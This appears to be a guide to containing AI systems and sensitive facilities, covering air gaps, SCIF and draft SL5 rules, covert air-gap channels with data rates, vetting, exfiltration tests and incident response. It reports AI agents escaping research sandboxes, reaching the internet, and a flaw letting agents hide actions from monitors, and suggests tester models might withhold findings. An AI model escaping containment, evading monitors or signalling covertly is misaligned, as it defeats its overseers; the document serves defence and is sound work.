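Sometimes an isolated system has to send information out, such as a fault report for the pump's manufacturer. The plant uses much the same procedure in reverse. A technician requests the export and lists what it should contain, a second person reads the export, and the plant records what left. Some US facilities for classified work also require permission even to copy files onto an approved disc, according to Hindustan Times.

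The reviewer can check an export properly only if it is short and simple. A page of text and a table of temperatures are easy to read, but a photograph or a large spreadsheet can hide data. The plant therefore exports text and numbers where it can. It never exports a model trained on the plant's records, because the weights may retain parts of them.

A drive can also bypass a limit on network bandwidth, because a person can carry a terabyte of model weights out of the building in a few minutes. Under the draft SL5 standard, transfers too large for a Weight Enclave's outgoing limit must go on encrypted physical media. Encryption protects the weights if someone loses or steals the drive, as long as the key travels separately. It doesn't stop an employee who has both the drive and the key, so large exports, like imports, need two people.

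Deleting a file from a memory stick usually removes only its entry in the list of contents. Overwriting the stick is better but still unreliable, because flash memory has spare cells that ordinary software can't reach, and old data may remain there. A safer method is to encrypt everything on the stick from the start and destroy the key when the stick is no longer needed. For the most sensitive material, the facility should destroy the stick as well.

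Wiping also can't make a malicious device safe. Some devices look like memory sticks but act as keyboards and type commands as soon as somebody plugs them in. The instructions for this are in the device's electronics, so erasing its files doesn't remove them. A facility should buy its drives from a supplier it trusts and never accept one from a visitor.

The invented plant avoids most of these problems by using each drive once. A new import drive goes from its packaging to the checking computer, then to the assistant's server, and then to a shredder. Export drives are a different colour, and staff never bring one back. Monthly deliveries use 12 import drives a year, which cost $240 at $20 each.

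## Securing rooms, devices and people

The firewall would not stop someone in the hypothetical plant's server room from plugging in a modem, photographing the screen or moving a cable to the wrong socket. The plant therefore has to control who enters the room, what they carry and what they may change inside.

### How a controlled room works

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which dates from 2010, is the US standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, known as SCIFs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) contains the accompanying building rules. A government accrediting official approves each SCIF and may accept an unusual design if it protects the room at least as well as the standard one.

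The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell with as few openings as possible. A typical wall has three layers of plasterboard and a sound-absorbing filling. If staff leave classified material out overnight and the building has no outer security, such as a guarded fence, the wall also needs metal mesh or plywood to slow intruders. Air ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches generally need bars. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within five if classified material is left out and there is no outer security.

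People outside the room should not be able to understand normal speech inside it. The sound rules guard only against accidental overhearing. According to the specification, they are not meant to defeat deliberate interception with listening equipment.

If nobody is watching the door, an automatic system must check two of three things: a badge, a personal number, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. It must admit an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and reject an authorised person no more than once in 1,000.

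Many secure rooms also have an entry vestibule, a small space between two doors. The US specification recommends one "when practical and permissible", mainly to block the view and muffle sound. In the draft SL5 standard for AI laboratories, Thiergart and colleagues require vestibules to stop intruders from following employees through the door. Their vestibules have interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person. Emersion Design (2026), a design firm, notes that the vestibule outside a SCIF typically has lockers where people leave their phones.

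Communication cables should enter through a single opening, each labeled with its exact use. Staff remove unused cables or, if they can't, disconnect and secure the ends. An inspector can then spot a line that nobody ordered, like the one to the forgotten modem at the hypothetical plant. Cables carrying unencrypted traffic between two SCIFs must run through a protected distribution system, hardened or alarmed pipework that makes tampering difficult. The SL5 draft calls for the same protection for all traffic that leaves a Weight Enclave's secure area, even if it is encrypted.

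A telephone must not transmit sound while it is hung up. A loudspeaker for fire announcements can work as a crude microphone, so the specification calls for one-way systems to have an amplifier that helps keep sound from travelling back along the wire. The security officer must also list the outside connections of the heating, lighting and power equipment, which a computer department could easily leave out of its inventory.

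### Red and Black Zones for AI hardware

Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules to AI by dividing a laboratory's buildings into two kinds of area. A Red Zone is a hardened area where people or machines may handle protected information. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it can be in the same building. In an AI data centre, for example, the hall of AI chips and the desks from which researchers use them would be Red, while the reception area and the office computers with internet access would be Black. People could walk between the two through a vestibule, but no data cable would connect them.

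Red Zones allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video conferencing. Engineers must physically remove or disable the radios in any equipment that has them, because software can switch a radio back on. A Red Zone can have a window only if a safety code requires one. The electricity supply passes through equipment that smooths out changes in demand, since the power a machine draws can reveal something about what it is computing.

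How much of ICD 705 a laboratory needs depends on what it wants to prevent. Soundproof walls do little to protect model weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too much to read aloud. They matter much more for research ideas, since two people can give away a new training method in a short conversation. The draft therefore lets a laboratory that is concerned only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys follow fewer rules than one that is also concerned about sabotage or theft of its research.

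A SCIF needs a government official's approval, but under the draft a laboratory's own security chief or site manager can certify a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. This is doubtful, because the certifier works for the company that paid for the building and wants to use it. An outside inspector would be better, even without government involvement.

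### Shielding against stray signals

Computers give off weak radio waves when they run. A nearby eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out part of what a machine is processing without putting any malicious software on it. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the measures against it. The main measures are metal shielding, filters on the power supply, and distance from potential eavesdroppers.

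The US specification for SCIFs calls for radio shielding in the walls only where a government TEMPEST specialist decides that a room needs it. Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, therefore overstates the protection in *Modernizing the Secure Area*. Fisher writes that a finished SCIF is essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and that a well-built one is immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping.

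A separate US specification, NSA 94-106, sets a demanding level of shielding. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* reports growing confusion about what SCIFs have to achieve, so a buyer should ask for a shielding figure, not just a "SCIF-grade" room. The SL5 draft calls for 100 decibels, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, for the racks that hold a laboratory's most sensitive models. Every 10 decibels reduces a signal's power tenfold, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether a lower figure would be enough.

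### Signals that malicious software sends across an air gap

Malicious software can also create a signal on purpose, for example by flashing a light, changing the speed of a fan or making a component give off radio waves in a pattern that represents data. A phone or another computer nearby picks up the pattern. *COVID-bit* (2022) describes an attack in which malware is already running on the isolated computer. An attacker therefore has to get through the import checks, or recruit an insider, before any of these methods can work.

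Researchers have demonstrated many such channels. Most figures in the table come from a comparison in *LED-it-GO* (2017). The figure for near-ultrasonic sound, which most people can't hear, comes from a 2013 experiment that *DiskFiltration* (2016) describes. The password has 20 characters, or 160 bits.

| Carrier | Highest rate | Range | Time to send a password | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
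| Radio waves | 4,800 bits per second | About 5–10 m | 0.03 seconds | Shielding, distance and a ban on phones |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.04 seconds | Cover the light, and keep windows and cameras away |
| Near-ultrasonic sound | 20 bits per second | 19.7 m | 8 seconds | Remove speakers and microphones |
| Hard-drive noise | 10,000 bits per hour | About 15 m at most | 58 seconds | Use drives without moving parts |
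| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | About 15 m at most | 11 minutes | Keep microphones out of the room |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 20 hours | Move the computers apart |

These figures are maximums from research demonstrations, and the highest rate may not be possible at the longest range. They are also several years old, so a facility with a serious adversary should assume that better methods exist.

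None of these channels is fast enough for stealing a large model's weights. Even at 4,800 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 53 years to send. But a spy who had already stolen an encrypted drive holding the weights would need only the key, and a typical 256-bit key would take 13 seconds to send by near-ultrasonic sound. A laboratory should therefore protect its keys from stray signals at least as well as it protects its weights.

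*ODINI* (2018) shows that magnetic fields can carry data out of a computer even through the metal shielding of a Faraday cage. The receiver has to be nearby, so keeping strangers and their devices at a distance still helps.

Most of these methods only send data out, so the attacker can't use them to send the malware new commands, but some work in both directions. *BitWhisper* (2015) describes two neighbouring computers that signal to each other by heating up and reading their own temperature sensors. *ODINI* mentions a 2017 method that uses the infrared lights on security cameras to pass data into and out of an isolated network, which is a good argument for SL5's ban on cameras in Red Zones. Screens can also leak data, and *VisiSploit* (2016) gives a range of about one to eight metres for images that flash too quickly or faintly for a person to notice.

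Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary a computer's radio emissions to communicate secretly. No outsider would then have to smuggle in malware, but the signal would still need a receiver.

Only a few facilities need to spend much on guarding against stray signals. All the attacks in ESET's review used USB drives, which are easier to use and much faster. To use stray signals, an attacker has to install malware, place a receiver nearby, and want only a small amount of data. That could make sense for an intelligence service seeking cryptographic keys from a classified site or a leading AI laboratory. A hospital or an ordinary power plant should spend on import checks first. The invented plant still takes the cheap precautions of banning phones from the server room, buying equipment without microphones, and keeping the server several metres from any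 computer with an internet connection.

### Procedures and the records they leave

A locked room doesn't help if an authorised person opens a connection inside it. The invented plant has eight procedures to prevent this, and each leaves a record that an inspector can check.

| Procedure | Failure it prevents | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each connection | A link stays open after its purpose has ended | The owner's dated decision to keep or close the link |
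| Change approval | Somebody opens a path that nobody has assessed | The request, the decision and a check of the finished work |
| Two-person authorisation | One dishonest or mistaken person acts alone | Two separate logins for the same action |
| Vetting by level of access | An unsuitable person gets a sensitive job | The date and result of the last check, next to the job's level |
| Contractor rules | A visitor installs, sees or takes something unnoticed | A visitor log with the escort's name and the work done |
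| Device checks at the door | A phone or radio enters the room | A list of approved devices, with serial numbers |
| Training | Staff break a rule because they don't know it | Dated results from a practical exercise |
| Removal of access on departure | A former employee's account or badge still works | The time of each cancellation, next to the leaving date |

A signature shows only that somebody filled in a form, so where possible the plant compares two records made by different people or machines. For instance, the door system's log should match the visitor log, and every new firewall rule should match an approved request.

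**Owners and changes.** A change at the plant starts with a written request that lists the connection, its purpose, the data it will carry and its planned end date. The connection's owner confirms the need, and a security engineer who did not make the request looks for new routes in or out. A third person then checks that the installers did only what the request described. At a SCIF, the security officer must immediately tell the accrediting official about any change that affects security. The procedure must cover building work as well as computers, because a new air-conditioning unit may come with its own modem.

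**Two people.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in guidance that the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating pairs to make collusion harder. Suppose a laboratory has 20 people who may copy model weights, and two of them secretly work together. If they can choose their partners, they can act whenever they like. If the laboratory picks a random pair each day, there are 190 possible pairs, so the chance of getting these two is 1 in 190. But over 250 working days, the chance that they share at least one shift is:

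1 − (189/190)^250 ≈ 73%

Rotation therefore delays collusion and makes it harder to plan but doesn't prevent it, so the laboratory still needs to watch what each pair does.

The institute also warns against requiring two people when a delay could endanger the public. At the invented plant, any technician can disconnect an outside link alone, but reconnecting it requires two people.

**Vetting.** The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The laboratory repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Higher levels also carry more duties. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those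 at the fifth must accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

The draft requires continuous monitoring as well as a check before hiring, because a single check would miss someone who later gets into debt or comes under pressure. It also brings in personnel and legal staff alongside the security team. Colleagues may notice that someone is angry with the company even when computer logs look normal.

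**Contractors.** The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires cleared staff to watch uncleared visitors at all times. Escorts for people who install or repair communications equipment must also understand the technology, because an escort who can't tell a repair from a new connection offers little protection. Diagnostic computers stay under control inside the SCIF so that technicians don't leave with classified data on a laptop. The visitor log records each person's name, organisation, citizenship, purpose and contact, and the security officer keeps it for two years.

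Contracts should settle who is responsible for what before work begins. For AI in industrial sites, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) advise owners to agree on these responsibilities with the AI maker, the equipment supplier and any company that installs or manages the system. Otherwise, each may assume that another is checking the outside connections.

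**Devices.** The US specification sorts portable devices into three levels of risk:

- Low-risk devices can't record or transmit. A calculator or a receive-only pager may enter with the accrediting official's permission.
- Medium-risk devices can record or transmit, but somebody can physically disable the feature. A simple voice-only mobile phone is an example.
- High-risk devices are harder to make safe. They include smartphones, cameras and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

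Medical devices have a separate review process because an employee can't simply leave a hearing aid in a locker. Anyone who brings an approved medical device into a SCIF must agree that the government may seize and examine it. The facility can also install phone signal detectors, but they won't detect a phone that is switched off.

People allowed to bring in devices are trained at the start and every year after. Everyone who works in a SCIF must know its emergency plan, and the facility must hold a drill at least once a year. The fictional plant adds an exercise in which a stranger with a toolbox asks to "just check a cable", because watching what staff do is a better test than asking whether they have read the rules.

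**Departures.** When someone leaves or changes jobs, the plant cancels their badge, accounts and remote access the same day and changes any door code they knew. It keeps a checklist of each person's permissions, because a manager is unlikely to remember every one an employee collected over ten years. When the plant cancels a software service, it also revokes that service's access the same day, because access tokens can otherwise stay active, as Zscaler's Drift token did.

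### When staff turn to public AI services

Staff can also take information out without meaning any harm. Suppose a technician at the invented plant can't get a useful answer from the maintenance assistant, so at home that evening he or she types the pump's fault history into a public chatbot and adds a photograph of a page from the manual. The isolated server has worked as designed, but the plant's data is now on another company's computers. No alarm goes off, because the data never crossed the plant's network.

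A ban is the obvious response. It is inexpensive and clear, and the plant can support it by blocking public AI sites on office computers and keeping phones out of sensitive rooms. But the plant can't control what people remember or how they use their phones at home. A ban also doesn't address the technician's need for an answer, which led to the behaviour.

The alternative is to provide a good internal tool. Some invented figures help to compare the two. Suppose staff want an AI system to answer 1,000 questions a month that involve sensitive material, and they break the rule for 5% of the questions they can't get answered internally.

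| Policy | Questions still without an answer | Leaks per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, with no internal tool | 1,000 | 50 |
| Ban, with a poor tool that answers 20% | 800 | 40 |
| Ban, with a good tool that answers 80% | 200 | 10 |

A poor tool does little to reduce leaks. The plant could match the good tool's result without providing any tool, but it would have to cut rule-breaking from 5% to 1%. A good tool might also get people used to asking AI more often. Even if the number of questions doubled, though, there would be 20 leaks a month, still fewer than under the ban alone.

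The rate of rule-breaking is the weakest assumption. It could rise if colleagues see each other using public tools without consequences, or fall if the approved tool makes breaking the rule feel unnecessary. The plant can't measure it well because people tend to hide violations.

An internal tool adds security risk because it collects sensitive documents in one place, and it needs the same boundary, updates and inspections as any other isolated system. It may also be too narrow. GE Vernova's assistant handles only eight types of question, so an engineer with any other question has to look elsewhere. University Hospital Bonn's general-purpose model covers more needs.

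The best policy is to combine the two, with a ban on putting sensitive material into public services and an internal tool good enough that few people want to break it. The invented plant also does three things to make the combination work:

1. It gives examples of what staff may ask a public service. A general question about how bearings wear out is fine, but the plant's own readings and drawings are not.
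2. It lets technicians mark an answer as useless, and somebody reviews these cases every month. They show which manuals or features the assistant lacks.
3. It doesn't punish people who promptly report a mistake. If a technician has pasted in a password, the plant needs to know that day so it can change it.

The third measure should not protect someone who leaks material deliberately or repeatedly. But if every slip leads to dismissal, staff will stay silent, and the plant will lose its best chance to limit the damage.

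### Cost, slower work and the limits of vetting

Fisher reports that a secure room built to ICD 705 costs several times as much as ordinary office space. In January 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence required every SCIF in the country to meet the standard by the end of 2028. Most defence companies spent much of that year deciding which of their older rooms were worth upgrading.

Staffing can cost even more over time. Keeping one person in a room around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times, which doubles the number to 8.4. Work is also slower, because visitors need escorts and nobody can look things up on a phone.

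The draft defines five clearance levels, but only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every desk connected to the isolated network must be in a Red Zone. Even researchers who never touch the weights would therefore need the top clearance, or a constant escort who has it, to work at those desks. That seems impractical for a laboratory with hundreds of researchers. A later version could solve this by letting people with lower clearance work alone in offices that have no access to a Weight Enclave.

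Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even the top clearance can protect against a leading state's intelligence service, because a private company can vet staff using only information it can lawfully obtain. Such a service could look for employees with clean records and then bribe or threaten them. Laws in some US states, including California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

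Governments could help AI companies vet staff by checking names against records that companies can't see. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum in June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed staff vetting as one form of help they could offer. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would cover personnel and building security. Such help is needed because current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges.

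Government involvement could also shut out people laboratories need. Just Security reports that US officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models until the industry objected. Citizenship is a crude measure of risk, because a foreign state can recruit citizens too. Checking each person would be fairer and probably more effective, but the SL5 draft still leaves open how to vet people from other countries to the same standard.

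Because vetting is uncertain, Thiergart and colleagues rely more on measures that work even when vetting fails. If a spy passes every check, the two-person rule still stops them from copying the weights on their own, and the bandwidth cap limits what they can send out. Neither measure can stop a trusted researcher from memorising a new training method and describing it to somebody after work.

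## Testing the isolation and responding when it fails

The invented plant now has firewall rules, an import procedure and a locked server room, but nobody has tested them. The plant should try to breach them itself before technicians start using the maintenance assistant. It should also decide in advance what staff will do if a barrier fails.

### The acceptance test

The plant runs six tests in order. The first five each try something that the isolation should prevent or survive, and the sixth repeats them.

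| Test | What the plant tries | Pass condition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outbound traffic | Send each type of traffic from the assistant's server to a test machine outside | The test machine receives nothing, the firewall logs every attempt, and an alarm reaches a person | A path that is open only some of the time |
| 2. Outside scan | Scan all the plant's internet addresses from another site | Nothing answers except the support broker, and only during an open session | Cellular modems, and programs that connect from inside |
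| 3. Ports and radios | Trace every cable, plug a laptop into unused sockets, insert an unapproved drive, and run a radio scanner for a day | Every cable is in the inventory, the sockets are dead, the server refuses the drive, and the scanner finds no transmitter | A radio that stays off that day |
| 4. Forbidden import | Submit harmless files that each break one rule | The intended check rejects each file, and staff record it | A new kind of attack |
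| 5. Lost services | Switch off the login, time and log services, first one at a time and then together | The assistant keeps working or stops cleanly, and no new connection opens | A service that is slow or gives wrong answers |
| 6. Repeat | Run the tests again after every change | The results are the same, or an approved change explains the difference | A change that nobody reported |

In the first test, the plant has to check for the traffic at the outside machine, because a program on the server may report that a message failed when the message got out and only the reply was lost. The plant should also send the same traffic from an office computer that has internet access. If the outside machine doesn't receive that either, the equipment is faulty and the clean result doesn't show that the server is isolated. The engineer should run the test from both the assistant's account and an administrator's,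 because the firewall software on the server may treat them differently.

For the import test, the plant prepares an unsigned program, a signed file with one character changed, an out-of-date version with a valid signature, and a service bulletin with a paragraph in white text. The staff who check imports shouldn't know which day the files will arrive.

The fifth test is needed because some programs look for a replacement when a local service disappears. For example, a server that loses the plant's own clock might try a public one. The engineer also switches off the firewall, and all traffic should stop. NIST calls this "fail secure" in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, meaning that the failure of a boundary device must not let data in or out. The catalogue also says that a system should be able to work in isolation and resynchronise when it rejoins the others. The engineer therefore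 checks what happens when the plant's log proxy comes back, because the server may try to send a whole day's backlog at once, and the proxy would reject everything above 1,000 records.

Repeating the tests matters because isolation is easy to undo by accident. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, ran an evaluation that was supposed to have no internet access, but a setup mistake let the models reach the public internet. Testing outbound connections just before the run would probably have revealed this within minutes.

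The scans can crash some old industrial controllers by sending them unexpected traffic. The invented plant can test its assistant at any time because the server is on the business network, but it should test the control network only during a planned shutdown or on spare equipment.

#### Why a clean result isn't proof

Suppose a forgotten device opens a connection for ten minutes once a day. A one-hour test that starts at a random time overlaps with those ten minutes only if it starts within a particular 70-minute period, so its chance of finding the connection is:

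70 / 1,440 ≈ 4.9%

If the plant repeats the test at a random time every day for 30 days, the chance of finding the connection at least once rises to about 78%. That still leaves roughly a one in five chance of missing a device that transmits every day.

Repeating the same tests doesn't help against a method that the testers haven't thought of. OpenAI spent part of August 2026 strengthening and attacking its own research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model still found a way out of one in September. A clean test therefore shows only that the methods tried that day failed, and the plant should record the result in those terms.

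### The exfiltration test in NIST's catalogue

SC-7(10), a control in SP 800-53, requires an organisation to prevent data exfiltration and to "conduct exfiltration tests" at a frequency it chooses. The previous revision, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-7 (10) PREVENT UNAUTHORIZED EXFILTRATION*, required only prevention. The testing requirement is an improvement because an organisation could otherwise claim to prevent leaks without ever having tried to cause one.

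The control covers accidental leaks as well as theft. NIST's suggested techniques include checking that messages follow a strict format, disconnecting outside links when nobody needs them, and comparing the volume and type of traffic with what is normal. They also include looking for "beaconing", the regular short signals that malicious software sends to its controller.

The invented plant can test for both kinds of leak with dummy data. An engineer puts a made-up document containing a unique phrase among the manuals, then tries to get it out through the logs, a support session, a picture in an answer and an export drive. To imitate an accident, the engineer crashes the software while it is reading the document and checks whether the fault report leaves the plant.

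The engineer has to measure how much data gets out as well as search the outgoing traffic for the phrase, because an intruder could encode the phrase. The log path should pass if no more than 500 bytes a day get out, since the plant's fixed record format already allows an intruder to send that much. With a limit of zero, the test would fail every time and staff would learn to ignore it.

NIST lets each organisation decide how often to run the tests. The control is part of the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, but ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows that the baseline doesn't set a frequency either. Thiergart and colleagues include the control in their draft standard for AI laboratories, also without setting a frequency. They rely mainly on the bandwidth cap, but a laboratory still needs the tests because some secrets are too small for the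 cap to protect.

If a path opens at a random time and the next test always finds it, the path stays open for half the test interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. Testing after every change is better still, since changes cause many of the faults. The plant runs a short automated test every night and the full set each quarter after it imports new software.

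### AI agents as testers

After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI tested its isolation by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, on a scale that human testers could not match. Kitson reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens and that the models included the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. At 25 tokens a second, the language model server at University Hospital Bonn would take about 127 years to write 100 billion tokens, although many of OpenAI's tokens were probably text that the agents read rather than wrote.

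The testing was meant to find out whether the containment would hold against models as capable as the ones inside it. In the continuous tests that OpenAI described in November, agents try to reach the live internet, escape other security boundaries, and communicate with agents they are supposed to be separated from.

The agents found weaknesses in the supporting services that OpenAI had kept and in the barriers between machines, and the company says it has fixed them.

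OpenAI also used the tests to help decide when to restart training. Its conditions for ending the pause were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system further. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat, large-scale tests of this kind are now part of its safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a particular piece of work is safe enough to go ahead.

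Using AI models to test the isolation is sensible, since a laboratory should know how well it holds up against its strongest model before relying on it. But the company that ran the tests and judged the results also wanted to resume training. OpenAI accepts that future models may find weaknesses that today's miss, so passing the tests is evidence only about models roughly as capable as the testers. A tester model might also fail to report something it found, which is a particular worry if the company is running the test because it doesn't fully trust its models.

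Outside reviewers can help with these problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several new weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this.

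### The slow response on 20 September

When OpenAI's model reached the outside chatbot on 20 September, both the isolation and the response failed. Other facilities can learn more from the failed response.

A human reviewer acknowledged the monitoring system's alert on Slack within three minutes, according to Hindustan Times. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the failure caused confusion about whether the run was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

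Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier. The reviewer acknowledged the alert, but that did not pause the run. The automatic stop may have made things worse, because people who expect a machine to act can assume nothing serious is happening when it doesn't.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The model sent the chatbot about 20 questions, one of which asked for the capital of France. OpenAI nevertheless permanently ended that model's training. It then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the second pause and that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

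OpenAI said that its safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second was correct. Neither assumption covered whether anyone would act on what the monitoring found. A safety case that relies on detection should include how quickly somebody will stop the activity and what happens if the first method of stopping it fails.

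### When to disconnect automatically

The amount of data that can leave during a delay is the transfer rate multiplied by the length of the delay. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from the September incident, in which the model sent only short questions.

| Time until the link closes | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, with an automatic cut | 1.25 MB | 1.25 GB |
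| 30 minutes, as OpenAI's rule allows for checking an alert | 225 MB | 225 GB |
| 2 hours | 0.9 GB | 900 GB |

Cutting the connection automatically after ten seconds instead of two hours reduces the possible loss by a factor of 720. With a low bandwidth cap as well, a thief would get only a tiny fraction of a large model's weights.

The drawback is that alarms are often false. Let *b* be the yearly chance of a real breach that the alarm would catch, and *S* the loss that an immediate cut would avoid. Let *f* be the number of false alarms a year, and *C* the cost of each unnecessary cut. Automatic disconnection is worthwhile if:

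*b* × *S* > *f* × *C*

Suppose the invented plant has a 1% chance of such a breach each year, and cutting the connection quickly would save it $500,000 if one happened. The expected benefit is $5,000 a year. If there are 12 false alarms a year and each takes $200 of staff time to sort out, they cost $2,400 a year, so the plant should automate the cut.

The result is very different if the plant depends on the connection. If each false alarm forced a turbine to shut down at a cost of $100,000, the 12 false alarms would cost $1.2 million a year. The calculation also leaves out the dangers of a sudden cut. Operators who lose their readings, as those at Davis-Besse did, may make a fault worse. An attacker who learns what sets off the alarm could shut the system down at will.

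Owners can solve this by choosing carefully which connections an alarm cuts. NIST's catalogue includes a control for isolating selected parts of a system on demand, which lets an owner separate a suspect machine without stopping everything else. At the invented plant, an alarm closes the outside links from the log proxy and the support broker. It doesn't affect the diode, the technicians' access to the assistant or anything on the control network. The security company stops receiving logs, but the server keeps its own copy.

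If a process depends on an outside link, the alarm should go to an operator who can put the equipment into a safe state before cutting the link. The plan should name that operator and a deputy, set a time limit, and state what happens if neither responds. For an AI laboratory's training run, the default should almost always be to stop the run, since a false alarm wastes some computing time but nobody's safety depends on the run continuing.

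An automatic stop also needs testing. The plant triggers its alarm on purpose every month and measures how long the links take to close. If they are still open after a minute, a technician pulls the cables without waiting to find out why the automatic stop failed.

### The response in eight steps

Suppose the plant's log proxy suddenly tries to send 50 MB in an hour, when it normally sends 5 MB in a day. The plant's plan, which is invented like the rest of the example, has eight steps:

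1. **Disconnect.** The alarm closes both outside links. A technician then unplugs them, because an intruder who controls a firewall could reopen a link that software had closed.
2. **Keep a safe manual mode.** Technicians go back to paper manuals. Engineers review any advice from the assistant that the plant has recently acted on, in case an intruder altered it.
3. **Preserve records.** An engineer copies the logs, the disks and the contents of the server's memory before anyone restarts the machine, since the memory is lost when the power goes off.
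4. **Revoke credentials.** The plant cancels every password, key and token that the affected machines held. It does this from a clean computer so that the intruder can't capture the new ones.
5. **Trace what the intruder reached.** Staff begin with the list of everything each machine can contact, and check the records at the other end of each connection.
6. **Notify.** The plant tells its managers, its vendors, the authorities and any outside organisation that the intruder may have reached through it.
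7. **Rebuild.** Engineers erase the affected machines and reinstall them from clean copies that date from before the first sign of trouble.
8. **Retest.** The plant repeats the full acceptance test, and two people approve the reconnection.

The order is a guide, and some steps should overlap. Disconnecting the plant doesn't stop an intruder from using a stolen key somewhere else, as the Drift attackers did with stolen tokens. The plant should therefore immediately cancel any credential that works from outside, even if the engineer is still copying the disks.

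Tracing is likely to take longest. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the attack on Hugging Face in July. In late September, it confirmed that its models had accessed information from the websites of US government bodies, including the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Days earlier, it had disclosed that its models had disrupted an Australian government website. By 23 October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A facility that keeps its logs for only 30 days could not do such a review, so it should consider the needs of an investigation when deciding how long to keep them.

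Rebuilding can also take weeks. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of these types of work were still waiting to move to upgraded environments, with safety research given priority. The invented plant can manage for that long without its assistant. A hospital or plant that can't should keep a spare server, already built and tested, that isn't connected to the one in use.

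### Who has to be told

Legal duties to report an incident mostly depend on the industry and the harm. In the United States, nuclear operators must report certain cyberattacks to the NRC, and hospitals must generally tell patients whose records they expose. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Deadlines and thresholds vary, so an owner should list the ones that apply, with telephone numbers, before an incident.

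Rules like these can miss a failure of isolation that does no harm. The September incident exposed no patient records and damaged no reactor, but it showed that the isolation around one of the world's most capable models had a gap and that the automatic stop didn't work.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) calls for air-gapping as the initial default for cyber-capable models and for an international body to record and track containment failures. Reporting would be mandatory even if a failure harmed no one, and the reports would eventually become public.

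Some evidence already suggests that this would help. OpenAI's disclosure in July, for example, led Anthropic to discover its own models' break-ins. Disclosure can also get flaws fixed. OpenAI's testers found a flaw in Brotli, a compression library. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them. A register would also let researchers estimate how often containment fails, which is impossible while each company chooses what to publish.

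The letter's proposal doesn't define a containment failure, set a deadline or explain who would punish a company that stayed silent. The body would receive far more reports than it could read if every blocked attempt counted, but it would learn little about near misses if only successful escapes did. Publishing too early could show attackers how to exploit a flaw that other companies still have. The letter's word "eventually" allows a delay while they fix it, but a company could use that delay to hide an embarrassing report, so the body would need to set a fixed time limit.
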